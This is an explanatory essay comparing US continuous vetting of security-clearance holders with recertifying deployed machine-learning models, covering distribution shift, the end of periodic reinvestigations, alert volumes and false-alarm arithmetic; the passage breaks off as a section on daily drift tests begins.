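# Continuous vetting of cleared personnel as a template for recertifying deployed AI models

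## How long an approval lasts, for a person and for a model

Continuous vetting is the system of record checks and inquiries that the United States government uses, after a first background investigation, to decide whether people with security clearances should keep them. It replaced reinvestigations of each person every five to ten years. Machine-learning models in hospitals, aircraft and military systems raise a similar question, because they stay in use for years after the tests on which their approval was based. Whether continuous vetting is a usable template for renewing these approvals depends first on how similar the two kinds of approval are.

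### The security clearance as a forecast

A security clearance is a federal agency's determination that a person is eligible to see classified national security information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) lists three levels, based on the harm a leak could do to national security: confidential (damage), secret (serious damage) and top secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). An agency with a job that requires access must sponsor the applicant, and in most cases the same agency makes the final decision.

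*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the research institute RAND wrote for the government, describes a vetting process with up to six steps. The person receives a conditional job offer, fills in a questionnaire and goes through an initial screening. An investigator then checks the answers against records and interviews, an adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible, and the person is enrolled in continuous vetting. Investigators collect both favorable and unfavorable information but have no say in the outcome. An eligible person still needs a position that requires access, a need to know the particular information and a signed nondisclosure agreement before opening any file.

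The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, does most of the investigating. An executive order of September 5, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), gave the department a second name, the Department of War. The order left the older name in statutes, but a defense bill that the House passed in July 2026 would change it there too, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026).

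Adjudicators apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence acting as Security Executive Agent. The thirteen guidelines cover areas such as allegiance, foreign influence, finances, drug use and the handling of protected information. A single entry in a person's history doesn't normally settle the matter. Adjudicators weigh how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time and the likelihood that it will recur, and then judge whether the whole person is an acceptable risk. They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

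A security clearance is a prediction, and the courts have treated it as one. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a Navy base that serviced Trident nuclear submarines after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Navy cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier convictions that he had left off his application, and his own statements about past drinking. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that an outside board could not review the merits of the denial. It described a clearance as "only an attempt to predict" a person's future behavior, and adopted a lower court's description of the exercise as "an inexact science at best". The prediction is based on more than past conduct, and close relatives in a hostile country can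 be a ground for denial even if the applicant has done nothing wrong.

So on a single date, an adjudicator uses somewhat older evidence to predict conduct that may be many years away.

### What certifying a model involves

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples. Developers supply training data, such as thousands of retinal photographs, each labeled with a doctor's diagnosis, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the diagnoses as closely as possible. The developers hold back other labeled examples, called the test set, to measure the finished model's errors.

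After testing, a responsible authority certifies the system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Depending on the field, the authority may be a regulator, a hospital committee or the military official accountable for a program. The statement of intended use matters as much as the test results, because the results apply only to cases that resemble the test set.

Four measures of error come up repeatedly in such decisions. Suppose that a model flags patients who probably have an infection.

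- **Sensitivity** is the share of infected patients whom the model flags.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of healthy patients whom the model also flags. It differs from the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which depends on how common the infection is.
- **Discrimination** is how well the model's scores separate infected patients from healthy ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one: 0.5 amounts to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.
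- **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies that follow. Of every 100 patients to whom the model assigns a 20 percent risk, about 20 should turn out to be infected.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more infections but causes more false alarms. A model can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. If every risk it predicts is twice the true one, it still ranks patients in the right order, but a doctor who relies on the numbers will treat too many of them.

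An adjudicator has no such figures for an individual applicant, and in *Egan* the Supreme Court doubted that any outside body could determine an acceptable margin of error for a clearance. The authority that certifies a model can record an acceptable margin for that model, which makes it easier to check later whether the approval still holds, because new measurements can be compared with it.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the margin was measured only on the test set. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) warn in *DC-Check*, a checklist for the data used to build and run models, that developers often assemble a dataset once, as a benchmark, and that good results on it don't guarantee good results on the same task in the world. They point to ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, where models did worse on a second version of the set even under controlled conditions.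 They also describe researchers who trained models to detect Covid-19 in chest scans early in the pandemic. The researchers used a common set of older scans as the healthy comparison group without realizing that those scans came from children, so the models learned to tell adults from children. A fault like this is present from the first day, and repeating the original tests five years later would not expose it.

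### Why the evidence ages

Even sound evidence loses force, because the subject can change, its surroundings can change, or the standard can change.

Three familiar kinds of change can call a person's clearance into question. The person may run up debts or start drinking heavily, a country where they have family may become hostile to the United States, or the government may rewrite its criteria. In a 2017 rule, the Department of Energy noted that new adjudicative guidelines superseded those it had applied since they first appeared in 1997. Walsh and colleagues explain that before 2017 some agencies, including the Defense Department, required applicants with dual citizenship to renounce their foreign citizenship or to give up or destroy their foreign passports, and that the government-wide standards no longer require either. The same applicant could therefore get a different answer after the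 change without having done anything differently.

People and models differ on the first of these points. People change without anyone deciding that they should, whereas a model whose developer has frozen its internal numbers changes only when someone retrains or modifies it. Those modifications leave a version history, and most people have no comparable record of how they have changed. Standards for models can also change, for instance when a hospital that once accepted 90 percent sensitivity decides that it now wants 95. But a frozen model becomes outdated mostly because its surroundings change, and machine learning has more exact terms for this than personnel security does.

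### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a model and the data that the model meets in use. Researchers also use the name dataset shift. Write X for the inputs, such as a patient's symptoms, and Y for the outcome, such as infected or healthy. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines the shift as any change in the joint probability P(X, Y), which is the frequency of each combination of input and outcome. There are two ways to split that quantity:

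P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome for a particular input. The three main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | The outcome for a given input, P(Y given X) |
| Prior probability shift | The frequency of outcomes, P(Y) | The inputs typical of each outcome, P(X given Y) |
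| Concept shift | The outcome for a given input, P(Y given X) | Usually the inputs, P(X) |

**The inputs change.** A clinic with an older camera starts using a model trained on sharp retinal photographs. A given photograph still implies the same thing about the eye, but blurred ones are now common, and the training data included few of them. Seedat and colleagues cite a real example, Google Health's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which failed on images of lower quality than those in its development data. All four measures can worsen in such a case because the figures in the certificate came from an easier mix of photographs.

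**The frequency of outcomes changes.** *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence differs between training and use, while infected people have the same features in both. Suppose a model that detects the infection has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. During an outbreak, 10 percent of patients are infected. Among 1,000 patients, the model flags 90 of the 100 infected and 45 of the 900 healthy, so two-thirds of its alarms are right. After the outbreak, only 1 percent are infected. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 infected and 495 of the 9,900 healthy, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are right. The model's sensitivity, false-alarm rate and discrimination are unchanged, but its calibration is now poor, because a patient to whom it still assigns a risk of 67 percent has a risk of about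 15 percent.

Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct for this kind of shift by multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the new background odds to the old. Here the background odds fell by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99, so the model's odds of 2:1 become 2:11, which is again 15 percent.

**The relation between input and outcome changes.** A lender's model predicts default from income, debts and payment history. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes how a change in interest rates can alter a loan's risk even when the borrower is the same, so the right answer changes while the application looks the same. Any of the four measures may deteriorate. There is no simple correction because, as *Shift Happens* explains, the relation has changed in an unknown way. A new standard for the right answer can also change the relation. When a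 classifier of newspaper articles moves to another city, different articles count as local news, though the articles themselves may be the same.

Real cases seldom match the three definitions neatly. The definitions fix some of the probabilities and leave others open, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often does not specify what happens to the rest. Several things can also change at once, as when a hospital takes in a new group of patients with different symptoms, a different rate of disease and a different response to treatment. The categories are still useful because they show that "the model has drifted" can mean a harmless change in the mix of cases, a fault that one multiplication can correct, or a model that no longer predicts what it was built to predict.

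### Elapsed time, known events and monitoring signals

An authority that accepts that its evidence ages must decide when to look again. A review can be time-driven, event-driven or signal-driven.

Time-driven review happens on a fixed schedule. Periodic reinvestigation worked this way, and so does a rule that a hospital must retest a model every two years. The review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it can catch slow changes and changes that left no record, but problems can go unexamined for years. If investigators return every five years and a problem starts at a random time between reviews, the wait averages two and a half years and can reach nearly five.

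Event-driven review begins when the authority learns that something has happened. Cleared people have ongoing reporting duties and may be vetted further when they change agency or responsibilities. For a model, the event might be a software update, a new group of users or an accident. The response can be quick and focus on what has changed, but it depends on someone having recognized in advance that this kind of event matters, and on someone reporting it.

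Signal-driven review starts with monitoring. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated checks that draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and on public records at any time while a person is eligible. Staff first assess whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators and adjudicators then gather the facts before deciding. The counterpart for models is drift detection, which compares recent data statistically with older data.

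A signal can only come from something that leaves a trace in the monitored data, as unpaid debts and arrests do. Loyalty is harder to monitor. The Security Executive Agent concedes that "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." The loan model presents the same difficulty, since a monitor that compares only applications will find nothing unusual until borrowers begin to default. Continuous vetting relies heavily on signals but still includes some inquiries prompted by events or the passage of time, which suggests that its designers did not expect record checks alone to be enough.

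The same guidelines govern a cleared person's initial and continued eligibility, whatever prompts the review. When adjudicators receive troubling information about someone already cleared, they also consider whether the person volunteered it, answered questions truthfully, sought help and has largely resolved the problem, and whether to suspend eligibility in the meantime. They can also recommend a warning, or continued eligibility with measures to contain a specific risk. A hospital could likewise suspend a doubtful model or restrict its use. The questions about candor apply differently to a model, because the guidelines assume that people supply relevant information about themselves and treat deliberate falsification as a serious concern in itself. For a model, that duty has to fall on the developer and the operator, who may have commercial reasons to keep the approval in place.

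## How continuous vetting replaced periodic reinvestigation

The United States government took about thirty years to move from reviewing cleared people on a schedule to reviewing them when a record check raises an alert. The two systems overlapped for several of those years, and parts of the older one are still in use.

### The rules from 1995 to 2018

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) created a single personnel security program for the executive branch. Section 3.4 required agencies to periodically reinvestigate everyone with access to classified information as carefully as they had the first time, because people's circumstances and characteristics "may change dramatically over time". Agencies could also reinvestigate someone at any point if they had reason to believe the person no longer met the standards. The order left the frequency of periodic reinvestigations to a presidential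 Security Policy Board. In practice, people with top secret clearances came up for review every five years and people with secret clearances every ten.

The order gave agencies limited means of checking on employees between reviews. Everyone with access had to consent in writing to the release of financial records, credit reports and records of foreign travel. But an agency could use that consent only in listed circumstances that gave it grounds for suspicion, for example if it had credible information that an employee was deep in debt or had become rich for no apparent reason.

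Continuous evaluation, the automated checking of records, does not require prior suspicion. *Executive Order 13467* (2008) made it compulsory for people with access to classified information by adding Section 3.5 to the 1995 order. President Obama's *Executive Order 13764* (2017) restated that requirement and also defined continuous vetting, a broader process of reviewing a person's background at any time to determine whether they still meet the requirements that apply to them. It made nearly everyone who works for the executive branch subject to continuous vetting, including people without access to classified information.

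In 2008, Executive Order 13467 also made two less conspicuous changes to the 1995 order that mattered later. It allowed agencies to base eligibility decisions on "appropriate automated procedures" as well as on the judgment of trained adjudicators. It also replaced the Security Policy Board with the Security Executive Agent throughout the 1995 order, so the Director of National Intelligence now decided how often reinvestigations took place. Section 3.4 still required periodic reinvestigation, but the Director also controlled how often the automated checks ran.

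Directive 6, *Continuous Evaluation* (Security Executive Agent, 2018), took effect on January 12, 2018. It made the agency that sponsors a cleared person responsible for checking government databases, commercial databases and other information lawfully available to security officials. An agency could build its own system or obtain the checks from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) or another investigative agency. Under the directive, the checks supplemented scheduled reinvestigations but did not replace them.

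Defense Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that they could not afford both continuous vetting and periodic reinvestigations. The department estimated that more frequent reinvestigations of certain clearance holders would cost $1.8 billion over fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The pressure to drop scheduled reviews therefore came partly from the budget, and a hospital that pays for both monitoring and regular retesting of its models can expect similar pressure.

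### How the scheduled reviews ended

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a government-wide reform, replaced the old schedule. ClearanceJobs' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Gets Visionary with New Vetting Doctrine* (2021), an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers, dates the reform's announcement to March 2018, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gives May in a proposed rule in the Federal Register. Investigators had a backlog of 725,000 cases at the time, and reducing it was the program's first task.

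On February 3, 2020, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of OPM signed a memorandum to all agencies on continuous vetting. It set minimum standards and let agencies that met them stop periodic reinvestigations once they had verified with ODNI that they complied (Government Executive, *Periodic Reinvestigations Are Out, Continuous Vetting Is In for Security Clearance Holders*, 2020). A memorandum cannot repeal an executive order, so the 1995 reinvestigation requirement remained, but enrollment in an approved system in effect became a substitute for the scheduled investigation. ClearanceJobs described the new measures as steps for staying in compliance with the reinvestigation requirements.

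Most agencies could not switch at once. ODNI and OPM's *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting*, a fact sheet on the memorandum, told them to prepare their budgets, staff, policies and computer systems for the transition. It also provided for extra measures to reduce risk between reinvestigations for people not yet enrolled.

Brian Dunbar, an official at the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which runs the program within ODNI, told ClearanceJobs that reinvestigation dates "will become a thing of the past". Security officers would ask when an agency had enrolled a person and whether any issues were present at the time, instead of asking whether the person's last investigation was recent enough, as they had before.

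Enrollment of cleared personnel then went quickly. *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (Aftergood, 2021) reported in February 2021 that agencies had enrolled more than two million people, nearly half of all clearance holders. According to *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting* (Vergun, 2021), DCSA had enrolled all of the Defense Department's cleared service members, civilians and contractors by October, about 3.6 million people.

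The old system took almost five more years to phase out. In May 2026, DCSA (2026) announced that cleared contractors no longer needed periodic reinvestigations. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) records that DCSA stopped offering them to agencies at the end of June, with a few exceptions. The council is a group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform for the President. DCSA is still completing the reinvestigations agencies had already ordered.

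### From a record to a decision

Directive 6 requires agencies to tell cleared people about the checks in initial and annual security training, and to stop checking anyone who leaves government work or no longer needs eligibility.

Software then looks for new records in the seven categories DCSA lists: terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility. "Continuous" is a slight exaggeration, because the system does not check every source at every moment. Under Directive 6, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center chooses the data sources and decides how often agencies consult them.

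Programmed conditions, which the directive calls business rules, help determine which records matter. Officials revise their criteria as they learn from the results. The 2020 memorandum changed the flags for overdue debts and some traffic fines. Dunbar said a $50 traffic violation might not be the best measure of trustworthiness.

A separate FBI service, Rap Back (short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back), tracks arrests. It keeps a person's fingerprints on file, compares them with other prints in the bureau's database, and sends a notice when the person's criminal record changes, so nobody has to repeat the search. DCSA (2026) traces the requirement to enroll people in Rap Back to a second executive correspondence, dated January 15, 2021. After a pilot with a few companies, DCSA scheduled general enrollment of contractors to begin only on April 1, 2026. The plan begins with people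 whose fingerprints DCSA has received since May 2018 and continues with those whose prints the FBI has held since June 2010. DCSA has set no date for contractors without prints on file. Most cleared contractors therefore spent five years in a continuous system without a service that DCSA calls a cornerstone of it, although other criminal checks covered them.

A match between a person and a record produces an alert. Some alerts repeat what the person or someone else has already reported. An **actionable alert** contains new information that a reviewer must assess, but it is not a finding against the person.

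The reviewer first checks whether the alert is valid, because the record may, for example, belong to someone else with the same name. Directive 6 requires investigators to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to confirm that discrepant or potentially disqualifying information concerns the right person, which can mean several attempts by different methods. The sponsoring agency also judges whether the information is relevant to eligibility and serious enough to investigate further. Agencies must normally discard information that the checks collect about other people, unless it is relevant to the cleared person's case.

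If the alert passes these tests, investigators gather the facts. In one case that Vergun describes, DCSA received an alert on July 31, 2021, about a warrant for attempted murder and felony assault over an incident the day before. Staff validated the alert and informed the person's security manager and the police. The police arrested the person, who lost access to classified information. Heather Green, then head of the DCSA office responsible for this work, said the next scheduled reinvestigation would have been five and a half years later. DCSA chose this example, and record checks work best on cases like it, since a warrant names a particular person and enters a database almost immediately. The case is good evidence that the checks can be fast, but it doesn't show what share of serious problems they find.

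Adjudicators then decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access. If access continues, DCSA may work with the person to contain a problem before it grows. Under Directive 6, no agency may take unfavorable action based solely on information it has not corroborated or verified.

Under the 1995 order, a person who faces revocation is also entitled to a written explanation, the documents behind the decision, a lawyer at their own expense, and a chance to reply in writing and in person. They can appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold any of these procedures by certifying that the procedure would reveal classified information and damage national security.

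Contractors also get a legal check before the Defense Department can deny or revoke their clearances. The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals reviews each statement of reasons after investigators and adjudicators have finished with the case. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the director reports that the hearings office reviewed 1,024 statements in the preceding year and rejected 90 of them, about 9 percent, as factually or legally inaccurate. The figures don't separate cases that began with an alert from first applications.

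The order of these steps would suit a model. After a drift alarm, someone would check whether the data feed was working, just as vetting checks that a record belongs to the right person. An inquiry would follow, and only then would the certifying authority decide. The protections for the individual fit less well. A person can lose a career if an agency revokes their clearance by mistake. A model has no comparable interest, so a hospital with a safe alternative could suspend one on an unverified alarm.

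### Maturity states 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0

Officials introduced the system in stages called maturity states, which are numbered like software releases. The table uses Vergun's account of what each state includes and enrollment information from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

| State | Record checks | Periodic reinvestigation | Position in mid-2026 |
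|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Criminal and terrorism checks, from high-value government and commercial sources | Continues | Most public trust staff enrolled at this level have moved on to 1.5 |
| 1.5 | Adds suspicious financial activity and foreign travel | No longer necessary | Covers the national security workforce |
| 2.0 | Further capabilities; in 2021 officials were still discussing social media | No longer necessary | Expected for the national security workforce in fiscal year 2028 |

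Full Defense Department enrollment in October 2021 was in state 1.25, so it did not by itself end periodic reinvestigation. Officials kept reinvestigating people on a schedule until the checks covered more kinds of record. Their decision to stop at state 1.5 depends on a judgment that the added categories, together with the other parts of continuous vetting, make up for the lack of a regular investigation. A hospital that wanted to stop retesting a model on a schedule would similarly have to judge which measurements must be in place first.

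State 2.0 depends on National Background Investigation Services, a computer system that DCSA is building to connect the databases and manage cases. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) found that delays in this system had slowed the whole reform. DCSA's September 2024 plan set development milestones through fiscal year 2027, and the council now expects the move to 2.0 a year after that.

### Enrollment and the remaining reinvestigations

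The council's quarterly figures show that periodic reinvestigations disappeared quickly and that continuous vetting spread unevenly. Nonsensitive public trust staff hold positions in which misconduct could damage public trust in government but not national security.

| Quarter | Reinvestigations scheduled | Enrolled, whole workforce | Enrolled, nonsensitive public trust staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 7,716 | | |
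| April–June 2025 | 2,811 | | |
| July–September 2025 | 1,364 | 72% | 27% |
| October–December 2025 | 337 | 74% | 34% |
| January–March 2026 | 100 | 74% | 35% |
| April–June 2026 | 73 | 78% | 54% |

Scheduled reinvestigations fell by 99 percent in five quarters, but enrollment in continuous vetting is well behind plan. Agencies were due to enroll all nonsensitive public trust staff by September 2025, but nine months later had enrolled just over half. In its main report, the council expects most of the rest to be enrolled by the end of 2026, while its supplement gives the end of 2027 for full enrollment. Agencies will begin to enroll low-risk staff in the summer of 2027, and the target for the entire workforce is September 2028. The council rates its progress on risk management as "Poor" and blames delays in improving continuous vetting.

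DCSA therefore withdrew the scheduled review while almost half of public trust staff were outside the system that replaces it. The gap in coverage is probably smaller than that, because many of these people were investigated recently and would not be due again yet. The council also expects agencies to lower their headcounts after recent cuts, which would raise the enrolled share. But someone who would have been due for reinvestigation this year, at an agency that has not enrolled its staff, may now get neither kind of review. A hospital would create the same gap if it canceled regular retests of its AI models when only some of them had working monitors.

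There is little evidence that the new system manages risk better than the old one. The agencies in GAO's survey named access to real-time information as the main benefit of the reform, and about 51 percent said they had become at least somewhat better at managing risk when taking on new staff. Among contractors, an estimated 22 percent reported an improvement and 45 percent no change, and an estimated 35 percent had trouble getting information about alerts. The risk questions concerned new arrivals, whereas continuous vetting mainly concerns people already in their jobs. The answers are also opinions and don't measure how many problems either system found.

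### What survived of the old system

Cleared contractors still have to fill in a questionnaire on a fixed schedule. DCSA announced in May 2026 that they must submit an updated one every five years, whatever their clearance level. People with secret clearances, who used to be reinvestigated every ten years, now update the form twice in that time. Contractors use either the SF-86 or its replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which DCSA has begun to introduce through these updates.

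A questionnaire can ask about things that leave no trace in a criminal or credit database, such as a close friendship with a foreign national. It also gives investigators a dated statement to compare with what they learn later. Its weakness is that the answers come from the person under review. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a regular declaration by the developer and the hospital about changes in the software, the patients and how staff use the results, including changes that no monitor records.

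Self-reporting provides some information between questionnaires. Green called it "a critical piece of continuous vetting" and said that DCSA would rather know about an incident before the system generates an alert. She encouraged people with money troubles to tell their security manager, who would most likely arrange some help. Under the 1995 order, employees are also expected to report information that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility.

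Agencies also still conduct full reinvestigations when there is a problem. At the committee's March 2026 meeting, Jaime Gordon of the Energy Department said that her department no longer reinvestigates people on a fixed schedule and does so only if continuous vetting produces an unusual alert or questionable information. The council's supplement describes a similar practice across the government. Agencies mainly use the few remaining national security reinvestigations to resolve significant issues that arise under continuous vetting, and will do so until new types of investigation are available. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to offer investigations under the new standards, and all the others are due to follow by the end of fiscal year 2027.

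Gordon gave the new practice as a reason why the department's reinvestigations now take longer. This is to be expected, because the easy cases are gone and every remaining case begins with a concern. The recent figures are therefore a poor guide to whether investigators have become slower. Similarly, a hospital that fully retested only the models that had triggered alarms would find more faults per test than before, but could not conclude that its models in general had become worse. A more serious consequence of the practice is that people whose checks find nothing may never face another full investigation.

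The military also relies on direct observation for some of its most dangerous work. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people whose duties involve nuclear weapons, such as those who guard or maintain them. A certifying official, often the unit's commander, decides whether a person is reliable enough for the work, and the evaluation continues for as long as the person does it. Supervisors and coworkers watch for changes in behavior. Medical staff report conditions and treatments that could affect a person's reliability, and people in the program must report their own problems. The official can take someone off nuclear duties while a doubt is resolved.

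A record check can reveal that a person was arrested last night, but a supervisor may notice that the person has stopped sleeping, which no database records. This kind of attention takes a lot of work and depends on colleagues being willing to report one another, so it would be hard to extend to millions of people. With a model, the doctor or operator who sees its outputs case by case fills the supervisor's role and can recognize an absurd output before any statistic changes.

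## Alert thresholds and the burden of false alarms

Automated checks can cover far more people than supervisors could watch, but someone has to deal with every alert they raise.

### Signals and thresholds

A monitoring system sends an **alert** when a signal passes a threshold. The signal might be the size of an overdue debt, or the difference between this week's patients and those in a medical model's test set. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much work reviewers get and how many problems go unreported.

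A record check in effect has two thresholds. The first is how closely the details in a record must match those of the cleared person, and the second is how serious the record must be before anyone needs to see it. Alerts that pass both can still differ greatly in value, but alert totals often don't distinguish between them.

- A **false match** is a record that belongs to someone else.
- A **true but trivial alert** concerns the right person but has little bearing on their trustworthiness, like the $50 traffic violation that Dunbar mentioned.
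- A **true and serious alert** concerns the right person and a real risk, like the warrant for attempted murder.

Better identifiers, such as fingerprints, reduce false matches. Reducing trivial alerts requires changing the rules that produce them, as officials did in 2020 for some fines and debts. An alert's seriousness doesn't determine whether it counts as actionable, because that category can include a trivial fine and exclude a serious arrest that the person has already disclosed.

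Drift alarms for a model can similarly come from broken data feeds, harmless changes in the patient population, or changes that ruin the model's accuracy. Statistical monitors also raise some alarms by chance, which has no close parallel in record checks. For statistical purposes, every alert that doesn't point to a serious problem is a false alarm, even if the record behind it is accurate.

### Alert volumes in continuous vetting

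Alerts that needed review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in April–June 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026). The number has since fallen, starting the following quarter according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers.

Growth in enrollment explains little of the rise. DCSA already had 3.6 million Defense Department personnel in the system in October 2021. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Tom Giancoli, a DCSA branch chief, put the number of enrolled contractors at about 948,000, or roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, which implies a total of about 3.8 million. A more likely cause is maturity state 1.5, which added financial activity and foreign travel to the records checked. An agency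 that connects a new data source will get more alerts even if nobody behaves differently, so alert volume is a poor measure of misconduct.

The Performance Accountability Council reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. For 3.8 million people, that is about 43,000 a quarter, well under half of the peak volume. Much of the difference may be alerts about matters already reported, but the two figures come from different quarters, so subtracting one from the other isn't reliable.

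Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in its latest quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. The department classed 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent as high, which would be about 460,000 low-risk alerts and 10,000 high-risk ones.

This is hard to reconcile with slides that the department supplied for a March 2026 meeting, which the Information Security Oversight Office published with the minutes. The slides show about 337,000 people enrolled and roughly 15,000 alerts across the department's components. Half a million alerts in a quarter would be about one and a half for every person enrolled in March, more than a hundred times the council's rate for new actionable alerts. The components' average times to adjudicate an alert ranged from about 15 to 71 days, all longer than the 13-day average. Perhaps the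 larger total includes every record the software returned, most of which were closed immediately, and the smaller total includes only the alerts that went to an adjudicator. Jamison's article summarizes another outlet's report and does not settle the question.

A third kind of count covers the investigations that follow alerts. DCSA's pending inquiries into issues raised by alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in April–June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplement. This number depends on how quickly investigators close inquiries as well as how many they open, so it can triple while the number of alerts is falling. Giancoli said DCSA has had difficulty reaching some of the people concerned, which would keep cases open longer.

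The inquiries add to a backlog that also includes new applicants. The supplement puts DCSA's total inventory at more than 152,000 cases, up from 98,000 in January, and attributes the growth to both the alerts and a surge in agency requests. For the same quarter, the council's main report gives 121,000, up from 101,000 three months earlier. The 18,000 additional alert cases would be a third of the first increase but nine-tenths of the second. But a footnote in the supplement describes the inventory as initial cases only, which should exclude alert inquiries. The backlog had not yet slowed new investigations. The fastest 90 percent of high-risk ones took 67 days on average, down from 90 a quarter earlier, though the council warns that the larger inventory could reverse the trend.

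Delays also affect people whose alerts may turn out to mean nothing. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told the advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. She asked DCSA to provide expected processing times and to let company security officers help resolve alerts. Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs wants the government to show how many alerts the system generates and how quickly staff resolve them.

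### How far to trust the figures

Poor records may explain some of these conflicts. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances at seven agencies in April–June 2024. It found 39 percent of them inaccurate and another 24 percent missing or incomplete. About half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 percent. GAO did not choose the agencies at random, but together they report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances.

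The data on how agencies handle alerts were among the worst. GAO could check six agencies on their average time to adjudicate an alert that needed investigation. Two had reported wrong figures and four had reported none. Agencies must also report how long they take to remove someone's access after a validated alert that indicates an imminent threat, but six of the seven had not supplied that figure. DCSA officials said their computer systems do not record it. There is therefore no average to compare with the quick response to the attempted-murder warrant in 2021.

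Agencies also interpreted the same measure differently. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, reported completing 839 adjudications of Top Secret clearances for contractors, but GAO counted 142 in the agency's case records. Agency officials said they had included decisions from continuous vetting, although ODNI had asked only for those from initial investigations and reinvestigations.

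GAO did not test the alert counts. It compared each summary figure with the underlying case records, so it would also have missed errors in those records. Alerts rose from 30,000 to 100,000, and a 50 percent error in either number would still leave an increase. The Homeland Security figures have no such margin for error, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how many alerts a comparable system for models would raise. A hospital can avoid this problem by recording every alarm from the first day, including its cause, how long staff took to resolve it and what they did about it.

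### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Even with accurate records, a large majority of alerts would be false alarms, because serious problems are rare. According to the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

Suppose an agency monitors 100,000 people, 10 of whom have a serious problem. Its checks detect 80 percent of serious problems and have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They flag 8 of the 10 and roughly 1,000 of the other 99,990. Reviewers get about 1,008 alerts, and only 1 in 126 concerns someone with a serious problem.

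The general formula uses the sensitivity s, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate p, which is the share of people who have the problem:

Share of alerts that are serious = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is tiny, the share of alerts that are serious depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Perfect sensitivity would catch the two missed cases but raise that share only from 0.8 to 1 percent. With sensitivity unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008 percent, or 8 people in 100,000, for half of the alerts to be serious.

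These alerts are still useful because they raise the probability of a serious problem about eightyfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 126. The absence of an alert is also reassuring, since only 2 of the remaining 98,992 people have a problem, or about 1 in 49,500. But an alert that is wrong 125 times out of 126 cannot justify a decision by itself, which is a statistical argument for the rule in Directive 6 that agencies may not act against someone on uncorroborated information alone.

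False alarms also accumulate. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm every quarter, about 18 percent will have had at least one after five years. In practice, the alarms would probably often fall on the same people, such as those with common names. Fewer people would then be affected, but some would have to clear themselves repeatedly.

### Fifty tests a day

Monitoring a single model can produce many false alarms because it involves many tests. A hospital might track 50 quantities every day, such as the patients' average age, the share of missing blood results and the model's average score. It compares each with its normal range and sets the threshold so that a quantity that has not changed raises an alarm on 1 percent of days.

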